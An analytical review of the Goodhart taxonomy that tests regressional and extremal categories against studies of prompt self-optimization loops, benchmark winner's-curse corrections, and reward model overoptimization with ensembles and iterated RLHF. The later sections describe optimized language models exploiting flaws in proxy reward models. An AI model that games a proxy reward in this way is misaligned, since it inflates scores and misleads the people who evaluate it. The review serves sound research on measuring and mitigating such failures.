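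Other formalizations divide the subject differently. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures how many bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. Unless that number is astronomically large, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy does worse than an agent with no information about the true reward. An agent with limited capabilities can still do better than the uninformed agent. This result depends on the optimizer's capability rather than on the tails of a distribution. Geometric models and models of limited resources use other quantities.

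In principle, a causal graph with two decision-makers could represent all four categories, with independent noise, a misfitted model, a forced proxy and a hostile agent as special cases. But the graph would only provide a shared notation. Predicting whether the goal rises, levels off or falls would still require the noise distribution, the shape of the misfit, the direction of the arrows or the adversary's payoff, and each of these requires a different kind of evidence.

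## Does the regressional category predict how far a noisy score misleads?

Predicting the size of a regressional error requires knowing the noise, which researchers can measure in test scores. When a developer compares systems on 16 questions, the proxy M is the score on those questions, and the goal G is accuracy on all questions of that kind. The error comes from which questions happened to be drawn. Researchers can estimate its size from the individual answers and check the estimate by asking more questions. Test scores are therefore the best case for the regressional category. If it can't predict the failure here, it is unlikely to do so for reward models, whose errors may depend on the outputs they score.

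*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports the most direct test so far, using a language model that rewrites its own instructions and keeps whichever version scores best.

### The loop and its selection model

A run starts with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each generation, the model receives its current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The program compares each version with the current instruction on the same selection set of n questions. Under the simplest rule, greedy acceptance, the highest scorer replaces the current instruction if it scored higher by any margin. Most runs used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77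 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Another 600 questions, not used in selection, stood in for the goal. They measure a rewrite's real effect with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

Hu and Tang assume that the real effects of one generation's rewrites are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s. Each measured effect adds two errors. All the rewrites share one of them, because the program compares them with the same instruction on the same questions. The other is specific to each rewrite and has a standard deviation e, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The shared error can't change which rewrite wins, and it averages zero on fresh questions. The winner's measured gain therefore exceeds its real gain by an average of

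κ · e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is the expected highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16. This is the shrinkage formula for normal noise, applied to the best of K candidates.

For example, suppose s is 8 points and e is 6 points with 16 questions. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the winner leads the average rewrite by about 10.3 points. Of that lead, 6.6 points (64%) are real and the other 3.7 are luck. With 256 questions, e falls to 1.5 points and the overstatement to 0.3 points.

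The winner can still be worse than the instruction it replaces. If the average rewrite in this example lowers accuracy by 10 points, the winner on 16 questions appears on average to raise accuracy by 0.3 points but actually lowers it by 3.4. Accepting only rewrites with a positive measured gain makes the overstatement larger, because a bad rewrite passes only when a large measurement error favors it. If a single rewrite is worse than the current instruction by exactly e, the error in its measured gain averages zero over all trials but about 1.5e over the trials in which it is accepted.

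Hu and Tang use "regressional Goodhart" for an extreme version of this, in which all rewrites are equally harmful (s = 0 and μ is negative) and each generation gets a fresh selection set. Greedy acceptance then takes a rewrite whenever the largest upward error among them exceeds the harm. Every accepted rewrite shows a gain, but real accuracy falls in each generation, on average by the harm times the probability of acceptance. Suppose the harm and e are both 6 points, and ignore the shared error. With four rewrites, the probability of acceptance is 50%, and the loop loses 3 points per generation. With 16 rewrites, the probability is 94% and the loss is 5.6 points. With four rewrites and 256 questions, the loop would accept a rewrite only about once in 8,000 generations.

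This is consistent with the earlier result that independent noise cannot push the selected candidates below the average of their pool. The accepted rewrites are as good as the average rewrite, which is worse than the existing instruction. So a decline in performance on the true goal is weak evidence against the regressional category when a system repeatedly compares an existing option with mostly worse ones.

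### Predicted and observed overstatement

Most rewrites after the first generation were harmful. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out questions, only 4% to 39% of these later rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting. The average later rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

Hu and Tang used these runs to check the noise model. They drew a mock selection set from the 600 questions, picked each generation's winner on it, and remeasured the winner's lead on the remaining questions. With 16 questions in the set, between 1% and 51% of the measured lead remained. Across nine settings and sets of 8 to 256 questions, the predicted share was off by 0.06 on average, or by 0.03 when they replaced the normal distribution with the actual distribution of effects. The noise therefore behaves roughly as assumed, but this was hardly a forecast,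 because s and e came from the same data.

A harder test used ordinary loops that made their own choices on small selection sets. Hu and Tang fixed μ and s from separate pilot runs before these loops began, and estimated the noise from each loop's own answers. The formula strictly applies only to first-generation rewrites, because no earlier choice has used their questions. For the 72 first-generation rewrites that the loops accepted, the predicted overstatement was 9.0 points with 16 questions, 3.8 with 64 and 1.3 with 256. The observed averages were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. Without the allowance for acceptance, the prediction for 16 questions would have been 6.0 points.

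The close match at 16 questions is partly luck. It rests on 21 rewrites, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.4 to 4.0 points. Errors in individual settings also cancel out. On TREC with the smaller model, the formula predicted an overstatement of 5.9 points, but the observed overstatement was 1.9. On Banking77, the figures were 7.0 and 12.9. Hu and Tang also decided on this comparison after the runs had finished. The formula gets the average size of the error and its dependence on n about right, but it predicts individual settings poorly.

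### The pre-registered study

Before starting the main study, Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses. They ran each acceptance rule eight times in each of four settings, with a new set of 600 held-out questions.

They also showed the model its mistakes on a pool of questions separate from the selection set, which helps to classify the failure. In their earlier runs, the mistakes came from the selection set, so the model could have tailored its instructions to those questions. That would have been an intervention on the proxy, as in causal Goodhart. With separate pools, only the selection step could favor the selection questions. The extremal category doesn't fit well either, because the selection and held-out questions came from the same source. The failure wasn't adversarial, because no second agent was trying to exploit the score, and few studies of Goodhart effects rule out the other categories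 this clearly.

The clearest result was that the loops' own scores overstated accuracy less when there were more selection questions. The final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy with 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. The gap shrank by about 15 points in three settings and by 10.5 on Banking77, where the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance.

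Larger selection sets should also lead to better choices, and they did on TREC. Increasing the set from 16 to 256 questions raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K there was no clear improvement, and no acceptance rule gained more than 3.1 points on average.

The pre-registered runs did not show the predicted net loss. In the exploratory runs on Banking77, greedy loops with 16 questions had ended an average of 5.4 points below their starting accuracy, but there were three runs and the loss was not statistically significant. In the pre-registered runs, they ended 0.6 points below, with a standard error of 0.7, and four of the eight runs lost accuracy. Their selection scores still rose by 12.5 points, so the score was badly misleading even though optimizing it did little or no harm.

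### Reused questions

Most systems of this kind reuse the same test questions in every generation, which the formula doesn't cover. Once a lucky rewrite is accepted, later rewrites have to beat its inflated score on the same questions. Unless they benefit from the same luck, that takes a real improvement or even more luck. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, and it would make greedy acceptance stricter than it looks.

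Several results fit this explanation, though none isolates the mechanism. With 16 questions, the scores of rewrites that replaced an earlier winner were overstated by an average of 5.2 points, while the formula gave 9.7. The greedy loops accepted only 69 rewrites in 640 generations. When Hu and Tang replayed single decisions with 16 newly drawn questions each time, greedy acceptance took a rewrite in 44% of them, but the rewrites also differed from those in the loops. In one exploratory setting, loops that drew new questions in every generation accepted about twice as many rewrites as loops that reused them. The loops with new questions gained 14.4 points and those that reused questions gained 21.3, with three runs each.

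Each new error was smaller than the formula implies, but the errors accumulated. With 16 questions, the current instruction's score was inflated, relative to the starting instruction, by 7.6 points in the first three generations and by 13.6 points in generations 11 to 20.

Hu and Tang also measured the overstatement in two published prompt optimizers. GEPA has a model reflect on a program's mistakes and rewrite its instruction, then returns the candidate with the best score on a validation set. MIPROv2 proposes a set of instructions at the start and searches among them. After 1,000 scored answers, GEPA with 16 validation questions showed a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77 it showed a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, where the model already scored 95%, it showed a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was 0.9 points worse. With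 256 validation questions, the shown and real gains never differed by more than 3 points. These errors are in the scores GEPA uses to select candidates. Its published results use separate test sets and don't contain them.

More validation questions did not improve GEPA's real gains, even in runs of 2,250 scored answers. Scoring a program on a small set takes fewer answers, so GEPA could build a pool of 91 programs with 16 questions but only 9 with 256. The extra search may have made up for the noisier choices. MIPROv2 considered almost the same instructions with both set sizes, and its real gain on TREC rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points with the larger set.

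The table compares the formula with what Hu and Tang observed. All overstatements are in percentage points.

| Case | Selection questions | Predicted overstatement | Observed overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation rewrites | 16 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| First-generation rewrites | 64 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Rewrites replacing an earlier winner | 16 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| Rewrites replacing an earlier winner | 64 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
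| GEPA on TREC, 2,250 answers | 16 | 14.1 | 26.5 |
| GEPA on Banking77, 2,250 answers | 16 | 12.6 | 18.8 |
| MIPROv2 on TREC | 16 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| MIPROv2 on Banking77 | 16 | 7.7 | 6.6 |

Outside the first generation, the formula can be wrong by nearly a factor of two in either direction. Its prediction is too low for GEPA, probably because GEPA builds new candidates from earlier winners on the same questions, so luck affects which candidates are built before the final choice. The prediction is too high for MIPROv2 on TREC, where instructions often tied for the best score on 16 questions. A normal distribution doesn't allow for such ties.

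### Correcting the score and correcting the choice

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, says regressional Goodhart seems the easiest form to beat: "just use Bayes!" Hu and Tang tried this. If μ, s and e are known, one can calculate each rewrite's expected real effect and accept the best rewrite only if that effect is positive. When the errors are independent, the measured gain must exceed −μe²/s². In the example with s at 8, e at 6 and μ at −10 points, the threshold is 5.6 points. Greedy acceptance, which uses a threshold of zero, is optimal only when the average effect of a rewrite is zero.

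The Bayesian rule worked for single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. The rule calibrated on pilot runs did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a rewrite in only 8% of decisions. About half of the rewrites it accepted were still harmful.

The advantage disappeared over whole runs with reused questions. In the pre-registered study, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (p = 0.06), and on GSM8K it was significantly worse. A rule that chose a rewrite on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy, which could be chance. A conventional significance test did much worse on TREC, losing about 7 points of the smaller model's gain and 12 of the larger model's.

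A better estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of business experiments, separates the error in the winner's score from regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 9 but score 9.5 and 11. The second option wins, and its score is 2 too high. Lowering that score to 9 makes the estimate correct, but the regret is still 1 because the choice hasn't changed. In the paper's simulations, picking the highest uncorrected score minimized regret whenever the options' true values differed. The best correction for the score depended on how large those differences were.

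In Hu and Tang's loops, the Bayesian rule ranks rewrites the same way as greedy acceptance, so it can change the outcome only by rejecting the top-ranked one. Greedy acceptance on reused questions was already rejecting most rewrites, so more caution would have prevented little further harm and could have blocked real improvements.

Correcting the reported gain was easier. Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggested using a second measure with independent errors. Hu and Tang did this by scoring the starting instruction and one from late in the loop on 64 questions never used for selection. For loops with 16 selection questions, this removed an average overstatement of 10.8 points and cut the typical (root-mean-square) error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so 64 questions remove the bias but are too few to show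 whether a particular run made modest progress.

### Leaderboards and prompt search

Selection also inflates scores when nobody rewrites anything. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied the top scores on 14 language-model benchmarks. To correct for the inflation, they repeatedly drew a random subset of the tasks, ranked the systems on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on all the tasks. They then scaled this excess down to match the full benchmark's larger size.

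The correction was tested by splitting each benchmark in half 200 times, ranking the systems on one half and checking the winner on the other. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points, which the correction reduced to 0.73. The correction is a real prediction because it was calculated from the first half alone, and it didn't require a pilot study.

On the full benchmarks, the estimated overstatement of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest value on a test of only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two systems tied for first place at 79.2% in a February 2026 snapshot, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. In Xu and colleagues' theory, halving the overstatement takes about four times as many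 tasks. Neither adding tasks nor applying the correction addresses training on the test questions or tailoring a system to them.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied automated prompt search with eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt's score on the questions used to choose it was on average 1 to 3 points above their reference. For mathematics prompts found by random search, this score and the reference agreed in only 21 of 44 cases on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

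However, the winner's curse accounts for only part of that gap. The reference is the expected score of a rule that spreads its choice over all the shortlisted prompts, so a prompt that really is better than the others would score above it even without the curse. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly chose a prompt on some questions and scored it on others, which removes most of the curse, the result was still up to 2.25 points above the reference. Choosing and scoring on the same questions raised the scores by another 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations of subject and search method. That difference is probably a better estimate of the curse.

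### What older statistics already supplied

All the numerical predictions above come from statistics older than the Goodhart categories. The example in which 64% of the winner's lead was real applies the breeder's equation, which animal breeders were using by the 1930s. In that equation, the next generation's improvement equals the parents' lead over the herd multiplied by heritability, the share of the variation that is passed on. The equation gives the real part of a rewrite's lead when s²/(s² + e²) replaces heritability. Decision theorists described the same bias in 2006 as the optimizer's curse, and auction theorists had analyzed the winner's curse in 1971. The Bayesian acceptance rule also has precedents, including in research on online experiments.

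Garrabrant listed regression to the mean, the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse as examples of regressional Goodhart, and never presented the effect as new. The category's own model, M = G + noise, implies that a winning score will be too high. Calculating how much too high requires the variances and the number of candidates, which the older formulas use. The corrections used by Xu and colleagues and by Berman and colleagues don't depend on the taxonomy. Hu and Tang use the taxonomy only to name their proposition about steady losses. The result closest to that proposition, the net loss on Banking77, was the one that did not replicate.

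The category may still be useful for deciding what to do, because more test questions reduce a regressional error but don't help if someone has tailored a system to the test. Garrabrant advises taking the option with the highest proxy value anyway, but in theory this is wrong when most of the alternatives are worse than the existing option. Yet in Hu and Tang's full runs, none of the more careful rules reliably beat it.

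### Is this Goodhart's law at all?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, argues that regressional Goodhart is not an instance of Goodhart's law. Even if seven-footers are better at basketball on average than shorter people, height is an imperfect guide to skill among tall people, but it was already imperfect before anyone selected on it. Selection has not made a good measure bad or caused a regularity to collapse. The reply proposes either dropping the category or widening the definition of Goodhart's law to include it, and favors reserving the name for failures beyond those an imperfect correlation already implies. It grants that the category might be worth keeping if its point were that even closely correlated measures diverge at the extremes more than people expect.

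Manheim answered mostly by pointing to his other work, which he said "either admits your points, or addresses them." He said that he and Garrabrant had drawn the connection to diverging extremes more clearly in their joint paper, and that his later posts might clarify the difference between the regressional and extremal categories. Manheim and Garrabrant do concede part of the objection in a footnote to that paper, where they write that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed" under Goodhart's name and related names.

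Manheim gives a more direct answer in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, where he argues that a metric inevitably correlates less closely with the goal among cases selected for scoring high on it. This happens in the normal model. If the goal and the noise have equal variance, the correlation is about 0.71 among all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by score. But a higher score still means a higher expected goal value, and the objector had already mentioned the falling correlation and set it aside as a technicality.

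Which of these matters depends on what the score is for. The objection seems right for someone who only wants a good candidate, since they can rely on the score as much as before. But the score is a poor guide to which of the finalists is best. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Xu and colleagues placed 13 of the 173 systems in a leading group whose order the test could not determine.

The same distinction applies to Hu and Tang's loops. In the first generation, the selection score is no worse a measure than it was before anyone used it, so by the objector's standard its overstatement is ordinary measurement error. The formula gives the average overstatement fairly well. When a loop keeps optimizing against the same 16 questions, its score on them becomes a worse measure of the instruction it has kept, which fits the familiar wording of Goodhart's law, but the formula doesn't predict how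 large that error becomes.

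## Does the extremal category explain why heavy optimization makes results worse?

When the noise in a proxy is normal and independent of the goal, selecting harder on the proxy improves the result less than the scores suggest, but it never makes the expected result worse. Optimizing against a reward model can make the result worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the best-known experiment interpreted through the four categories, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that gold scores rose and then fell as they optimized harder. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart.

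### The gold-model experiment

A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the researchers labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

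They then optimized a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. Afterwards they shifted the gold scores so that the unoptimized model averaged zero, and rescaled them to have a variance of 1. A negative average means that the optimized model had a lower average gold score than the unoptimized one.

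Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The gold model is only a stand-in for good judgment, as one example in the paper shows. When the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy rated highest out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The highest-rated of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The highest-rated of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

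### Two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score R followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β are positive and differ between methods and between reward models. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so the researchers don't expect it to hold for very small d.

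The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β) with height α²/(4β). (α/(2β) is the location of the maximum, although a caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) The curve returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence.

The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is βd. It returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

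The paper plots its coefficients without listing them, so the following example uses invented ones. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve gives these values:

| n | KL divergence | d | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 2.3 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.28 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | −0.10 |

For reinforcement learning, if α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 0.74 when the KL divergence is about 55 and returns to zero at about 403.

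In the experiments too, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the two methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning's gold score peaked higher.

### What was predicted and what was labeled

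The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10, and judged the formula's predictions accurate. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from small divergences to larger ones, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had rejected an alternative partly for extrapolating badly. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

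None of this required the Goodhart categories. Someone who had never heard of them could have made the successful prediction that a parabola fitted to part of a curve would continue to fit. The category labels appear later, in the paper's discussion.

Gao and colleagues link the linear term to regressional Goodhart. They prove that when the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold score rises in proportion to the proxy score. In their experiments, the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d. They therefore suggest that the gap between the proxy score's slope and α measures the regressional effect.

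This reading could have produced a numerical forecast of α. If the scores for a given prompt are normally distributed, the best of n draws averages 1.28d to 1.35d standard deviations above the mean, for every n from 2 to 60,000. If the proxy and gold scores also have a correlation of ρ among ordinary answers, and the error is purely regressional, α should be about 1.3ρ, in standard deviations of the gold score for that prompt. With a correlation of 0.5, α would be about 0.65. Researchers could measure the correlation before optimizing and compare the predicted α with the observed one, but the paper reports no such check.

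The gap between the slopes is also harder to interpret because the researchers had rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's confidence on held-out pairs. If the error were purely regressional, that rescaling should already have removed much of the overstatement.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links β, the coefficient of the term that causes the decline, mostly to extremal Goodhart. On this account, optimization produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the model's scores for such answers are less reliable. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data but stop being better beyond some length. β shrank smoothly as the proxy reward models grew, which the paper interprets as larger models being more robust.

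This explanation is plausible, but they say only that they "expect" it to be the main one. They didn't specify a boundary beforehand or measure whether the proxies became less accurate on unfamiliar answers. The explanation fits reinforcement learning better than best-of-n, because reinforcement learning can produce answers that the original model would almost never write. In best-of-n, the original model writes every candidate, and it also wrote the training pairs, so even the best of 60,000 answers, though rare, comes from the same distribution.

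*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also attributes overoptimization to outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, without calling it extremal, so the explanation doesn't depend on the category's name.

### Could independent noise cause the same fall?

Gao and colleagues recognized that a falling gold score could be explained either by noise that violates the assumptions of their proof or by some other Goodhart effect. Heavy-tailed independent noise violates those assumptions and can make the goal value rise and then fall without any change of regime, so the shape of the curve alone can't establish an extremal cause.

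A gold score below zero would be stronger evidence, because selection on independent noise can't push the average below its starting level. The fitted best-of-n curve falls below zero once the KL divergence exceeds four times its value at the peak. The experiment stopped at a KL divergence of about 10, so it could have shown a negative score only for proxies whose gold scores peaked before a KL divergence of about 2.5, which corresponds to roughly the best of 32 samples.

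The text of the paper doesn't say whether any gold score ended below zero. It says that the declining term implies an unbounded loss in the limit, but this extrapolates from the fitted formula. With heavy-tailed independent noise, the curve would eventually flatten and approach zero from above. A parabola could fit the early part of that decline quite well.

Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in open reward models, which makes heavy-tailed noise a less likely explanation, but the extremal category isn't the only alternative. If bad answers have more variable scores than good ones, the gold score can fall even when every answer is of a familiar kind. The causal category is also possible, and Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of both causal and extremal Goodhart.

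Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe the same curve in regressional terms in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, attributing the rise and fall under best-of-n to the winner's curse. But the winner's curse alone doesn't imply a fall, since it also occurs with normal independent noise, where expected quality doesn't fall. Explaining the fall also requires an assumption about the tails or about how the error depends on quality.

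### Stopping before the fall

Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that, as n increases, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state the theorem for any true reward that is bounded and never negative.

When we pick the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, the average true reward can change direction more than once as n grows. Suppose that an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 80th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. A random answer is worth 0.15 on average. The best of 10 by proxy score is worth about 0.50, the best of 100 about 0.10, and the best of 10,000 almost 1, so the average rises, falls and rises again. If the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy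 rank increases, the average also changes direction at most once, because it can't do so more often than the true reward does across ranks.

Someone who stops optimizing at the first peak might miss a higher one. For the same reason, a falling curve is less informative about what would happen under still heavier optimization.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues deliberately built an extremal failure. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where the two moved in opposite directions. As expected, the true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell. They also tested a softer selection rule, which chooses among the n responses at random but favors those with higher scores. Even when they corrupted only the top 5%, this rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from roughly n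 = 50 onward. The experiment shows that an extremal error can produce this rise and fall, but not that extremal errors cause it in ordinary reward models.

They also trained small proxies on a gold model's preferences and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell, a suitable choice of n or of a softer rule avoided the decline. They describe another possibility, in which the proxy is so at odds with the true reward that any selection would push the true reward below its starting average, and the best policy would be not to select at all. Such a drop would rule out independent noise as the explanation.

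Their method for choosing when to stop requires true scores for a sample of responses but no knowledge of why the true reward falls. Stopping early is Garrabrant's remedy for extremal Goodhart, but it helps just as much when heavy-tailed independent noise causes the fall, so its success is not evidence for either category.

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

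### Averaging several reward models

Averaging might seem a better way to distinguish the two kinds of error. Suppose that each reward model's score is the goal plus a shared error plus a private error, and that all three are independent. If Var(S) is the variance of the shared error and Var(E) that of each private error, the average of k models has an error variance of

Var(S) + Var(E)/k.

If the goal and both errors each have a variance of 1, the goal accounts for a third of the variance in a single model's score. With five models its share rises to 45%, but adding more models can never raise it above 50%.

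But an error can be independent of the goal without being independent across models. For example, reward models trained on the same mislabeled comparisons may share a regressional error. Extremal errors can also differ between models, because reward models that agree on familiar answers may guess differently about unfamiliar ones. Averaging reduces only the errors that models don't share, so it doesn't separate extremal errors from regressional ones.

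Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They repeated the gold-model setup with open models and trained five proxies on the same data, varying only the random initialization of the output layer and the order of the data. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. They compared three ways to combine the proxies' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies.

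All three methods beat a single reward model under best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the plain average still overoptimized, while the other two methods did not. Those two work only when the reward models disagree, so much of the harmful error must have differed between models. In reinforcement learning, the same two methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to eliminate it, and performed worse as a result.

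Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed during reinforcement learning. When training maximized the plain average, the variance among their scores rose almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. This is evidence against the simplest regressional account. If the private errors were normal with a constant spread, the average would be independent of the disagreement, and favoring high averages would leave it unchanged. An extremal account predicts the increase, because the models should differ more about unfamiliar answers. But heavy-tailed errors could also produce it, since a very high average would then often come from one model's very large error.

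Two other details of the study complicate the extremal explanation. The researchers found it hard to see any decline under best-of-n without label noise, so they used noisy labels to make it visible. Random label flips are close to pure noise, yet they helped cause a decline that the standard account attributes to unfamiliar answers. The reward model with the highest validation loss also did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust.

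#### Errors that every reward model shares

Coste and colleagues used a synthetic gold model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The runs differed only in their random seeds, which also determined the sample of pretraining data.

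The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about the outputs that one of them ranked highest. Models from the same pretraining run as that one rated those outputs more favorably than models from other runs did. Two models from different runs chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time. The disagreement grew as reinforcement learning proceeded. This is roughly what an extremal failure should look like, because the models' agreement on familiar data was a poor predictor of their agreement after optimization.

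Combining reward models from different pretraining runs also worked better than combining models from the same run. On a summarization task, outputs optimized with a single reward model of the largest size beat the unoptimized language model's outputs 85.3% of the time. Averaging five such reward models raised the win rate to 87.3% when they came from the same pretraining run and to 90% when they came from different runs.

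Even in the more diverse groups, averaging could not correct some errors because every member made them. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five changes in the optimized outputs that all members of a group rewarded. In one task, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and included fewer numbers.

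The researchers suggest that optimization moved the outputs to regions where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. This is an extremal explanation, and the summaries fit it fairly well. Human judges had preferred slightly longer summaries, and training extended that preference far beyond the range of the data. The lists fit less well because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the data showed no simple link between lists and quality that could later break down.

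The experimenter can also miss overoptimization when the evaluator shares the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues saw less overoptimization when they evaluated outputs with a larger reward model trained on the same data than when they used a separate language model as the judge. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their synthetic results might not transfer to human judges.

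Later results conflict on how separate the members of a group of reward models need to be. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimization* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score and compared three separate reward models with a single model that had three output layers. Both reached similar gold scores, which is surprising if the benefit comes from canceling independent errors, because the three output layers shared almost all the rest of the model. But *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which groups that differed only in their output layers did worse against reward hacking than groups whose members each had additional trainable weights.

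### Retraining on fresh outputs

Retraining the reward model comes closer to testing the extremal explanation. If the model fails because the optimized answers are unlike its training data, retraining it on new judgments of those answers should help. Developers already do this by repeatedly collecting preferences, retraining the reward model and optimizing the language model.

Gao and colleagues derived how much it should help. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the final score is

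k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the score at a given total distance. This gain depends on β, not α, so they concluded that retraining reduces only the declining part and does not change regressional effects. With the earlier values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, one round covering a distance of 7.4 gives a score of 0.74. Splitting the same distance into two, three or four rounds gives 1.25, 1.55 or 1.76. They cautioned that the formula must fail when the rounds become too short.

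Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four such rounds using a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter language model and proxies with 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, they collected preferences on the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains became small after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. These diminishing gains are consistent with a logarithm, but also with many other formulas.

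The method closest to Gao and colleagues' assumptions, which continued each round from the previous round's language model so that distances accumulated, did worst. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Restarting from the original model each time worked much better, and pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a loss of variety in the model's outputs, which limited how much later rounds could correct earlier damage.

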